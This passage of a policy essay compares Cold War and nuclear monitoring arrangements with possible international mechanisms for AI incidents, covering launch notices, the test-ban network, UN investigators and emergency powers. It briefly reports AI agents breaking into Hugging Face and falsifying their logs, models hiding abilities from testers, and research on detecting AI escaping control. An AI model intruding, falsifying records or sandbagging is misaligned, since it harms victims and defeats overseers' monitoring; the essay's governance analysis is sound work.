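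The criticism applies much more strongly to the system of alerts Bessent described. Sending an alert means admitting that something has gone wrong at home, so officials will look for reasons not to send one, and a vague threshold gives them those reasons. A vague threshold also makes silence hard to interpret. If both sides had agreed to report every unauthorised entry into government systems, silence would be some evidence that nothing had happened, or at least that nobody had noticed anything, but without such an agreement it is only weak evidence.

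Even a prompt alert has to be believed. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. A state that had attacked deliberately could also blame a runaway system. Suppose the victim thinks accident and attack equally likely, and that a government would send this explanation after every accident and after four out of five deliberate attacks. Receiving it would then raise the victim's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 56%.

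The estimate would rise further if the explanation came with something an attacker would not want to give away, such as the agents' full logs, the addresses they operate from and the means to shut them down. If only one deliberate attacker in ten would hand those over, the victim could be 91% confident that the incident was an accident. Governments could agree now on what to hand over, just as Washington and Moscow exchanged their tapes before they needed them. But the logs might reveal how an American or Chinese company's best model works, and a government that fears losing its lead may prefer to leave its rival unsure.

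## Agreed conduct at sea and notification centres

An alert about an AI incident depends on an official deciding that something has gone wrong and being willing to tell a rival. Governments can avoid this problem by agreeing on everyday conduct, so that nobody has to declare an emergency. Washington and Moscow did this in 1972, when they adopted rules for warships and aircraft that meet at sea, and again in 1987, when they agreed to open a pair of message centres, which still exchange routine notices.

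### Collisions and close passes

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and Soviet and American crews regularly harassed each other. Captains steered at one another to see who would turn away first, pilots flew low over ships, and gunners aimed at ships they had no orders to attack. Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan as it kept them away from an aircraft carrier. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber passed close to the carrier USS *Essex* several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard. The historian David Winkler listed some 250 hostile encounters from the years before the agreement, according to Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of his book. A captain with a few minutes to decide could easily have mistaken such an encounter for an attack.

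The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval officers negotiated in two short sessions, away from political attention, and the governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, lists the rules. Ships must keep well clear of each other and must not obstruct formations or carriers launching or landing aircraft. A ship watching another must not endanger it. Crews use agreed signals to show what they are doing. Nobody may simulate an attack, shine a searchlight at another ship's bridge or launch objects towards it, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side also warns of dangerous activities at sea, normally three to five days ahead. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

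The Soviets had wanted a minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, partly because it could have limited where American ships sailed. A fixed distance would also have given captains a limit to approach and argue about. The vaguer wording relies on naval officers to recognise dangerous seamanship.

If one navy thinks the other has broken a rule, it complains through the naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy, without involving diplomats. Once a year, delegations led by admirals meet to review the incidents. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, quotes Vice Admiral John Weinel's instructions to the American delegation before the first review, in 1973. He told them not to posture or look for secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right.

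In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet crews of repeatedly harassing the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the IncSea review meeting due in May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. His argument prevailed, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings.

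### How much the agreement achieved

Sean Lynn-Jones judged the agreement a success in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), crediting the navies' shared interest in avoiding accidents, their direct contact and the lack of publicity. Winkler also found that incidents fell substantially in the first decade. Pedrozo, citing an article by a retired admiral, writes that they fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years.

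These counts are weak evidence that the agreement caused the fall. Relations between the two governments were improving in those years, and Soviet crews were gaining experience on the open ocean. Encounters in the air had already dropped sharply without any agreement once American satellites could photograph the Soviet Union, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018). But the agreement also gave officers a reason to report minor breaches they might once have ignored, so the count may understate the improvement.

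Specific complaints that led to changes are better evidence. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese who were searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. John Lehman, the navy secretary, said that year that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". Lehman was building up the fleet to fight the Soviet navy and had little reason to flatter it. The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. The agreement therefore probably prevented some dangerous encounters, though nobody can say how many.

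### Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. That autumn a Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missiles, and Soviet officers feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real strike. In September 1987 the American and Soviet governments signed the agreement to set up the centres.

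*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes a narrower institution than the senators had wanted. The centres pass on the notices that arms control treaties require, in formats that negotiators agreed beforehand, and do not manage crises or discuss nuclear doctrine. Because the formats are effectively authorised in advance, nobody has to ask a minister before sending a notice. Staff at the American centre, in the State Department, translate each incoming notice and send it to the agencies that need it. The operators test the line every two hours. By 2023 the American centre was serving 13 agreements and communicating with more than 50 countries besides Russia.

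The centre can also carry unplanned messages. On 11 September 2001 the attack on the Pentagon cut the usual military link to Moscow just as American forces went on high alert. The deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell the Russians that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

A 1995 case shows what can happen without such a channel. Norway told the Russian foreign ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people, but they admit that little public evidence links the centres to the absence of accidental escalation.

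In 2013 Washington and Moscow began to exchange notices about cyber incidents through the centres, so that neither would mistake a criminal's work or an accident for an attack. The American centre recorded only 26 cyber messages from 2017 to 2022, including those exchanged with other European states, against almost 12,900 notices under the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. New START required a notice whenever a specified event happened to a missile or bomber, while a cyber notice usually requires an official to decide that an incident is serious enough to mention. The proposed alerts between Washington and Beijing about AI would have the same weakness.

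### What stopped in 2023 and what continued

Russia suspended New START in February 2023. On 29 March its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that all exchanges under the treaty had ended, including warnings of missile tests. The next day he reversed part of this, saying that Russia would still give notice of launches under a separate 1988 agreement (Associated Press, *Russia to Keep Missile Test Notices Under Cold War-era Deal*, 2023). He would not say whether that agreement covered every test that New START had covered (ClickOrlando, *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*, 2023).

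| Notices | 2022 | After Russia's suspension | After New START expired on 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, under New START | 891 | None | None due |
| American, under New START | 1,182 | Sent voluntarily until June 2023 | None due |
| Launches, under the 1988 agreement | In force | In force | In force |

Officials told TIME in 2023 that they expected Russia's messages to fall to less than a tenth of the 2019 number. The centres kept testing the line. In March 2026, after an American missile test, Ryabkov said the 1988 agreement was working (B92's *Moscow admits* (2026)). In May, according to SpaceWar, the Kremlin said it had notified Washington before testing its new Sarmat missile. Russia had offered to keep observing New START's limits after the treaty expired, but no treaty has replaced it.

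The United States has proposed that all five permanent members of the Security Council notify one another of launches, but they have not yet agreed to do so. China gave little warning before it tested a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

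### Why the Chinese agreements worked less well

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but they set no rules of conduct. The collision near Hainan three years later showed how little the talks had changed. The two ministries added rules for encounters between their ships in November 2014 and between their aircraft in 2015. These resemble the 1972 rules, but they are voluntary.

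In the talks, the United States wanted to make its intelligence-gathering flights and voyages near China safer. China wanted an end to such operations within 200 nautical miles of its coast, which it regards as hostile. Washington and Moscow broadly agreed about who could sail where. When they disagreed in 1988, and Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, they settled the legal question with a joint statement the following year. No such settlement between Washington and Beijing is in sight. In November 2025 officers from both sides reviewed recent encounters and how well they were following the 2014 rules (CGTN (2025)). The Chinese navy again criticised American patrols in its statement on the meeting, according to Fine Day Radio's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*.

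China also often uses ships that no agreement between navies covers. In March 2009, two cargo ships working with Chinese government vessels tried to snag a cable that the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable* was towing, and then stopped in front of the *Impeccable*.

Pedrozo opposed a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement partly because it would raise the Chinese navy's prestige. But prestige helps explain why the Soviets kept to theirs. Captain Edward Melanson, who took part in the reviews, observed that dealing directly with the Americans under the agreement set the Soviet navy apart from the other Soviet services. Pedrozo's claim that China's navy did not merit such treatment is also harder to defend now that it has more ships than the American navy.

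Political disputes also interrupted the talks. Beijing suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024 (Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume* (2024)). The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, more than in the previous decade. The suspension can't explain all of them, because the count starts almost a year earlier. Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the region, said in December 2023 that the risky interceptions seemed to have stopped since Presidents Biden and Xi met that November. The talks were still suspended then, so a political decision in Beijing evidently mattered more than the talks did.

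### The argument from routine

The rules at sea apply every day, so nobody has to agree that there is a crisis before following them. A captain can stay clear of a carrier without conceding anything about who is in the right. An adversary has much less to dispute than under NATO's Article 5 or the Iran snapback, because the rules don't depend on a threshold being met or a vote being passed.

Routine also makes unusual behaviour stand out. Suppose that one in every 10,000 missile launches detected by a radar is an attack, that the rest are tests, and that an attacker sends no notice. If governments announce 99% of their tests, an unannounced launch has about a 1% chance of being an attack, 100 times the starting figure. If they announce only half, the chance is 0.02%, and the radar crew learns very little from the missing notice. An attacker could disguise a strike by announcing a test, but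 launch notices include the launch and impact areas, which the crew can compare with the missile's path.

The same calculation shows that the more reliable the notices are, the more alarming a missing one becomes. A notice system therefore needs staff on duty at both ends who can ask at once whether someone has forgotten to send a notice.

Two governments could apply this to AI by exchanging a short form every day. Each would state whether any AI agent from its country had entered the other's computer systems without permission. An official who wanted to hide an incident would then have to lie in writing, while under an alert system he could just do nothing. The form would not help if the company had not told its own government or did not yet know about the incident. OpenAI took a week to work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Advance notice of large hacking tests, with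 their dates and the network addresses they will use, would help the victim trace such an attack sooner, but a rival could also learn from the notice when a company was testing an important model.

### When one side stops wanting the rules

For the most part, these arrangements last only while both sides want them. Nobody could make Russia send its New START notices or make China attend the talks, and the rules do little to restrain a pilot with orders to provoke. In March 2023, the American military said a Russian fighter had hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, though Russia denied touching it.

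But governments do not want all the rules equally. Russia tied its return to New START to an end to American support for Ukraine, so withholding the treaty's notices gave it leverage. Withholding launch notices would mainly have raised the risk that the Americans mistook a Russian test for an attack. It also matters who has to keep the rule. In Moscow in 1980, the Soviet officers repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. They valued their contact with the Americans and had their own reasons to protect it. A foreign ministry looking for a way to show displeasure would not have shared those reasons.

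Russia was able to suspend New START and keep sending missile launch notices because a separate 1988 agreement required them. Governments that want routine AI notices to continue through their next dispute should therefore keep them out of any larger deal over chips or trade, and let the technical staff who exchange the notices run the arrangement.

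## Monitoring bodies that rival states can trust

The weakness of launch notices and incident alerts is that the government whose conduct is in question writes them. A monitoring body gathers the facts itself, so a response need not depend on one side's word. The most developed such body monitors for nuclear explosions, and its members include states that accuse one another of cheating.

### Listening for nuclear tests

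The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. It cannot enter into force until all 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has built most of the monitoring network anyway. The treaty text published by CTBTO (2023) provides for four kinds of station.

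| Type | Stations | What they pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170, of which 50 send data continuously and 120 on request | Waves through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80, half of them also able to detect gases | Radioactive traces |

The full network will have 337 facilities in 89 countries, including 16 laboratories. By February 2026, 307 of the facilities had been certified. The host state owns and runs each station. The organisation pays most of the costs and has the right to check the equipment. Stations sign their data digitally to expose tampering.

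Computers there combine the signals, and member states receive automatic lists of events one, four and six hours later, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Analysts issue a corrected list within two days. Ground and sound waves can point to an explosion but cannot show that it was nuclear. Analysts need radioactive traces to show that, and these may drift for weeks before they reach a station.

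Every member has equal access to the raw data and the analysis, and more than 100 national centres receive them. A government that distrusts the staff in Vienna can do its own calculations. The staff may not take instructions from any government. They apply agreed criteria to screen out events that look natural, and each state makes the final judgement about whether any of the rest were tests.

### North Korea, and the stations that went quiet

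The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. More than twenty seismic stations recorded the first, although its yield was less than a thousand tonnes of TNT and the network was barely half built. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon. No station found such traces after the second test, in 2009. After the third, in 2013, a station in Japan detected them 55 days later.

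North Korea announced each of those tests, so nobody had to be persuaded that they had happened. These cases show that the sensors work, but not that rivals would accept the evidence against a state that denied testing.

Russia gave the network a harder test. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval range near the White Sea killed at least five people, and American officials linked it to a nuclear-powered missile. Four of the network's stations recorded the blast. Two days later the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, and others followed. The CTBTO was told of communication problems, while Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. Within a fortnight at least two stations resumed transmission and began to send their stored data.

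The accident did not breach the test ban because it was not a weapon test, but it showed the risk of letting host states run the monitoring stations. Russia hosts more than thirty facilities and could stop all of them from sending data. It could not do the same to stations in Norway or Kazakhstan, and the gap in the data drew more attention to the accident. Switching off a station is most effective at hiding radioactive traces, which the wind may not carry to any other station, and least effective at hiding seismic waves.

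### The suspected test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing, which President Trump had announced the previous October. On the day of the accusation the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test (CTBTO (2026)). Eleven days later he said the stations had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a test, and that the data alone could not establish their cause (CTBTO (2026)).

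Floyd's two statements are compatible, but each side could quote the one it preferred. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, relied on a single magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. The Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR found a wave pattern that could fit an explosion, but small earthquakes also produce that pattern, and they said they could neither confirm nor refute the charge. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, by the seismologist Kitov (2026), lists three possibilities: a test too small for the network, a test the analysts missed, or no test.

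DiNanno also alleged that China had muffled its explosions by setting them off in large underground cavities. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 U.S. National Academies report that found this technique could shrink the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. A 300-tonne test would then look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes. Seismologists who have recordings of older explosions at the same site may be able to detect something that small, but detection alone would not prove what it was.

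Shared data did not settle the matter because officials who start with different beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same weak signal. Suppose a signal is four times as likely to come from an explosion as from an earthquake. An official who thought a test was as likely as not will become 80% sure of it, while one who started at 5% will reach only 17%. If the signal were a thousand times as likely to come from an explosion, they would nearly agree, at 99.9% and 98%. The network did at least narrow the dispute, because neither government claims that China tested anything large.

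The treaty allows on-site inspections in doubtful cases, but only once it is in force, and the United States and China are among the states holding that up. An Executive Council of 51 states would have 96 hours to decide on a request. Approval would take 30 votes, so 22 members could block it. Once the inspectors had sent their first progress report, the inspection would continue unless a majority of the council voted within 72 hours to stop it (CTBTO). A country under inspection would then need 26 votes to stop it, instead of the 22 needed to block the request. States know in advance that if they ask for an inspection without good reason, they can lose the right to ask for others.

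Meanwhile, each government is improving its own instruments. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off a large underground chemical explosion to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

### Investigators who lost their mandate

Two UN bodies went further than the CTBTO by naming violators. Both needed the Security Council to renew their mandates, and Russia vetoed the renewals.

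In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) were already establishing whether attacks had happened, but had no authority to say who was responsible. By the end of 2016 the new investigators had blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one with mustard gas. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. Two days later they concluded that the government was responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, which had killed more than 80 people. Russia cast two more vetoes in November and the mandate expired.

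Russia complained, correctly, that the investigators had never visited the town, which they thought too dangerous. That was a reason to doubt one finding or to send them there, but hardly a reason to have no investigators.

A UN panel of experts had monitored compliance with sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, while thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel had been reporting on suspected arms deals between North Korea and Russia. It had to stop work within weeks of the veto, although the sanctions have no end date and still bind every UN member.

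Other governments replaced both bodies, in different ways. In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers. No state has a veto at the OPCW, and in 2020 its team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, formed a team to replace the North Korea panel. All eleven are on the same side of the dispute. Their reports may well be accurate, but a government friendly with Moscow can dismiss them more easily than reports from a panel with a Russian and a Chinese member.

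The OPCW's solution is the better model. The organisation moved the decision to a body where a large majority could outvote the accused state's allies, who remained members and continued to hear the evidence.

### Inspectors without access

The International Atomic Energy Agency's mandate in Iran lasts as long as Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no state can end it with a veto. The agency's staff interpret what they find, and its board votes by majority. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and Iran accused the agency of supplying the pretext for the attack.

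After American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, Iran suspended cooperation, and the inspectors left in early July. Some returned in August and visited undamaged facilities, but not the bombed sites, which they most needed to inspect. In November, after the snapback and a board resolution criticizing Iran, Iran declared its September agreement with the agency void. In October 2026 the agency's head was still asking for access.

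Even before the strikes, owning the monitoring equipment had not helped the agency much. From February 2021, Iran kept the recordings from some of the agency's cameras and said it would hand them over only if sanctions ended. Monitoring equipment gives early warning only if it sends its data out of the country in real time.

| Body | Who controls the sensors or sites | Who interprets | Who can end the mandate |
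|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban network | Host states, which send the data out as they are recorded | Each member state | No single state, though a host can stop sending |
| Syria investigators, 2015–17 | Syria and armed groups controlled the sites | The investigators | Any permanent member of the Security Council, at each renewal |
| North Korea panel, 2009–24 | Governments supplied much of the evidence | The experts | The same |
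| IAEA in Iran | Iran controls the sites | Agency staff, then the board by majority | No single state, though Iran can shut inspectors out |

A monitoring body that names culprits is more useful as part of a trigger, because its finding can start the response without further argument, but the culprit and its allies then have a strong reason to get rid of it. The CTBTO has probably lasted partly because it accuses nobody. However, this leaves the factions to argue about what happened, which an adversary can exploit. The screening criteria suggest a compromise in which states agree on a calculation beforehand, the staff run it on data that everybody holds, and any member can repeat it. This works only if states can agree on the calculation and on what to measure, and they have barely begun to do so for AI.

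### The bodies that study AI

Several international bodies assess AI, but none has anything like a network of sensors. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. It summarises published research without recommending policies. Over 100 experts contribute, and about 30 governments nominate advisers. Editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, and the United States declined to back the second.

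The UN General Assembly created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals and not for their governments. The Assembly approved the members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel released its first thematic brief, on safety and the loss of human control, on 21 September 2026. The Tribune quotes the panel's view that the break-in at Hugging Face showed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the American vote could not stop the panel, but the Assembly gave the panel no power to demand data. The secretary-general has asked laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

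The national institutes that test models come closer to being monitoring bodies. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, formed a network in November 2024 and have run joint tests to see whether their methods give the same results. China is not a member. The British and American institutes test some models before release by agreement with the companies, which can mostly choose what to show them.

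On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for stronger controls on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries the names of 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. It calls for companies to accept mandatory tests before release, by outside evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and for governments to report serious incidents to one another. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

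The proposed institution would cover the first two steps of a collective response, detection and agreement, and would convene states for the third. What they would do then remains open, much as it does after a NATO member invokes Article 4. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds.

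The United States and China, where companies develop nearly all the most capable models, did not sign it, and neither did Britain, France, India or Japan. The signatories have some power, since the European Union already requires companies that sell the largest models there to report serious incidents, but they could not send an inspector to a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements between Washington and Beijing are probably out of reach for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he suggests that each country should reduce risks at home for its own reasons and tell the other roughly how.

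If governments create such an institution, its founding document will matter as much as its monitoring tools. The Security Council could give it binding powers, but any permanent member could veto the renewal of a mandate with an end date. The General Assembly could create it over American or Chinese objections, but could not oblige either country to let it in. A treaty could avoid a veto and oblige the states that join to let it in, provided that its drafters did not repeat the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's rule that 44 named states must all ratify before it takes effect.

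### What outsiders can observe

Some parts of AI development are physical and hard to hide. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so their sales records would show roughly how many exist and who first bought them. The records would be much less useful for locating chips that have since been resold or smuggled.

Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment that large data centres need. California's law counts a model as frontier if its training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer with 100,000 chips of the kind that was standard in 2023, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do that many in 29 days, using about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A developer who can wait ten months needs only 10,000 chips and 14 megawatts, as much power as many ordinary data centres use, and newer chips need less power for the same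 work. Electricity use also does not show whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Tests show what a model can do, which is closer to what a trigger should be based on. But testers need access to the model, and a capable model might hide its abilities from them.

A monitoring body can also look for traces of incidents. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists and listed twelve signs that an AI system has escaped human control. Outsiders can easily collect conversations that users post online or notice an agent doing far more than its task requires, but they would struggle to detect a system copying itself onto other computers unless a regulator could demand the data. Bollinger and colleagues have most confidence in watching traffic to the few cloud providers that run the strongest models, since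 an agent that depends on such a model must contact its provider at every step. This method fails if the agent can run on its own hardware. They concede that nobody has validated their methods on a confirmed loss of control, and that monitors can't detect one in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone.

### Why these data are harder to share

| What can be observed | What it leaves uncertain | What sharing it would give away |
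|---|---|---|
| Chips made and sold | Where they are and what they compute | Customers, and the state of a country's stockpile |
| Data-centre power | Whether the site is training a model | Little, if only totals are shared |
| Test results | What the model would do outside the test | The model's strengths, and sometimes how to reproduce them |
| Incidents and logs | Whether anyone noticed or reported everything | Security holes, customers' data, the company's methods |

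Seismic waves cross borders whether or not a government wants them to, so a station in Kazakhstan could record an event at Lop Nur. Most evidence about an AI system stays on the computers of the company that runs it, so an AI monitor cannot work without the host state's cooperation, which is useful but not essential to the test-ban network.

The test-ban data are also fairly harmless. Governments use them to issue tsunami warnings and scientists use them to study whales, so members benefit from the network even if nobody tests a bomb. A rival might learn from an AI agent's logs how the model works and which systems it can break into. Sheehan sees a similar risk in sharing tests, because in some fields working out how to test for a dangerous ability is close to working out how to build it. He would share techniques that do much more for safety than for capability, and discuss the others only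 in general terms.

A seismologist at a government station loses nothing by reporting a tremor, but AI companies have reasons to keep their incidents quiet. Bollinger and colleagues therefore propose an international monitoring body that developers neither run nor pay for, with branches in several countries so that no single government can close it. At first it would be limited to public sources, but it would work with the national institutes to gain access to private ones.

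A company could also make later edits to its agents' logs detectable without revealing the logs in advance. Every day it would send the monitoring body a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs, a short code calculated from them that discloses nothing about their contents. After an incident, the company would open the logs to inspectors, who would recalculate the code. If anyone had edited the logs, the codes would not match. One of the test-ban treaty's inspection rules would carry over fairly well. The host may shield secrets unrelated to the alleged breach, but may not use that right to conceal a breach. The fingerprint cannot show that the logs were complete when the company made it. If an agent falsified its records as it went, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, the codes would match even though the logs were false.

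## Emergency powers and the limits placed on them

Logs can help inspectors find out what an AI system did, but somebody still needs legal authority to switch it off. Governments often get that authority from emergency powers, which let an official do things that would normally need a new law or a court's permission.

A government that can act quickly in a real emergency can also act quickly against its opponents. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president rule by decree in an emergency, and parliament could cancel his decrees by majority vote. When it cancelled one in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament and reissued the decree. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, Hitler's government used the same article to suspend civil liberties, and never restored them.

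Fear of abuse can split support for a power that nobody has misused yet. In July 2025 the United States rejected changes to the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks. Its health secretary and secretary of state claimed that the changes would let the organisation order lockdowns, though it could still only recommend them. An adversary who wanted to prevent a law on AI emergencies could make the same argument, and it would be harder to rebut because a power to shut down companies could actually be abused.

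### Five controls

Lawyers usually try to limit emergency powers in five ways. They can have one person declare the emergency and another use the powers, as the Roman Republic did when a consul named somebody else as dictator for at most six months. They can also let another body end the emergency, set an expiry date, allow courts to review the orders, and require officials to report each use.

Some of these controls slow the response more than others. If a legislature must approve an emergency before it begins, a few members may be able to block it. If the legislature votes only on whether the emergency continues, the official can act at once and opponents can vote against it later. The usual advice is therefore to make emergencies easy to start and hard to prolong. American law now makes them easy to start but not hard to prolong.

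### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a declared emergency for forty years. It counted about 470 legal provisions that gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president could still declare an emergency, but Congress could end it by a vote of both houses, without his signature. An emergency would also lapse after a year unless the president renewed it.

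The Supreme Court removed the main control in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*. The House of Representatives had voted to overrule the immigration service's decision to let Jagdish Chadha remain in the country after his student visa expired. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the 1976 act in 1985 to comply. Ending an emergency now takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a president with the support of 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going.

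In February 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Both houses voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. A second resolution failed in the same way that autumn. Judges let construction continue while lawsuits were pending, and Joe Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office.

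Congress has ended an emergency by law only once, in April 2023, when it terminated the one for COVID-19. President Biden signed the resolution, but he had already announced that he would let the emergency end in May. The National Emergencies Act also guarantees members a quick vote on ending an emergency, but either chamber can suspend that guarantee. In March 2025 the Republican majority in the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days toward the deadline for a vote about tariffs, which kept the deadline from arriving that session.

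Presidents have declared more than ninety emergencies under the act, and roughly fifty are still in force. The oldest dates from 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis. An emergency expires after a year unless the president extends it by publishing a notice, so the expiry date does little to limit the power. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by President* list 23 yearly renewals, up to September 2024, of the emergency that George W. Bush declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

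The count overstates the abuse, because most of these emergencies support financial sanctions on foreign governments and officials, and Congress would probably approve many of them if it had to vote. Since it doesn't have to, nobody can tell which ones it would approve. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 would have ended each new emergency after 30 days unless both houses approved it. The bill passed in committee but never became law.

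### What the courts did about tariffs

In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling, migration and the trade deficit, and used a 1977 law on emergency economic powers to put tariffs on most imports. Importers and several states sued. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs.

Court review worked, but slowly. By the time the justices ruled, the first tariffs had been in force for about a year and the government had collected well over $100 billion. The justices decided what the law allows a president to do in an emergency, but not whether a decades-long trade deficit was one. Judges are generally reluctant to second-guess a president on that question, so courts are better at stopping an unlawful measure than at ending a doubtful emergency.

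Trump immediately turned to a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that permits temporary tariffs of up to 15%, but only for 150 days unless Congress extends them. Congress can still write limits like this after *Chadha*. It may not cancel a president's action by its own vote alone, but it can pass a law under which the action ends automatically unless Congress votes to continue it.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

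The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a system based on this idea in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written in response to the September 11 attacks. The president would be able to act alone for a week or two. After that, the emergency would continue only if the legislature voted for it, and each renewal would need a larger majority. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to lead the committees overseeing the emergency, with a right to the government's information.

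| Period | Votes needed to continue | Smallest blocking coalition in a house of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None |
| Next two or three months | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 21 |

A governing party can usually supply the first majority alone, but with 55 seats it would need five opposition members at the next vote and 25 by the last. A government that used the emergency to weaken the opposition would therefore lose its powers within a few months, while one facing a real and continuing threat could probably find the votes.

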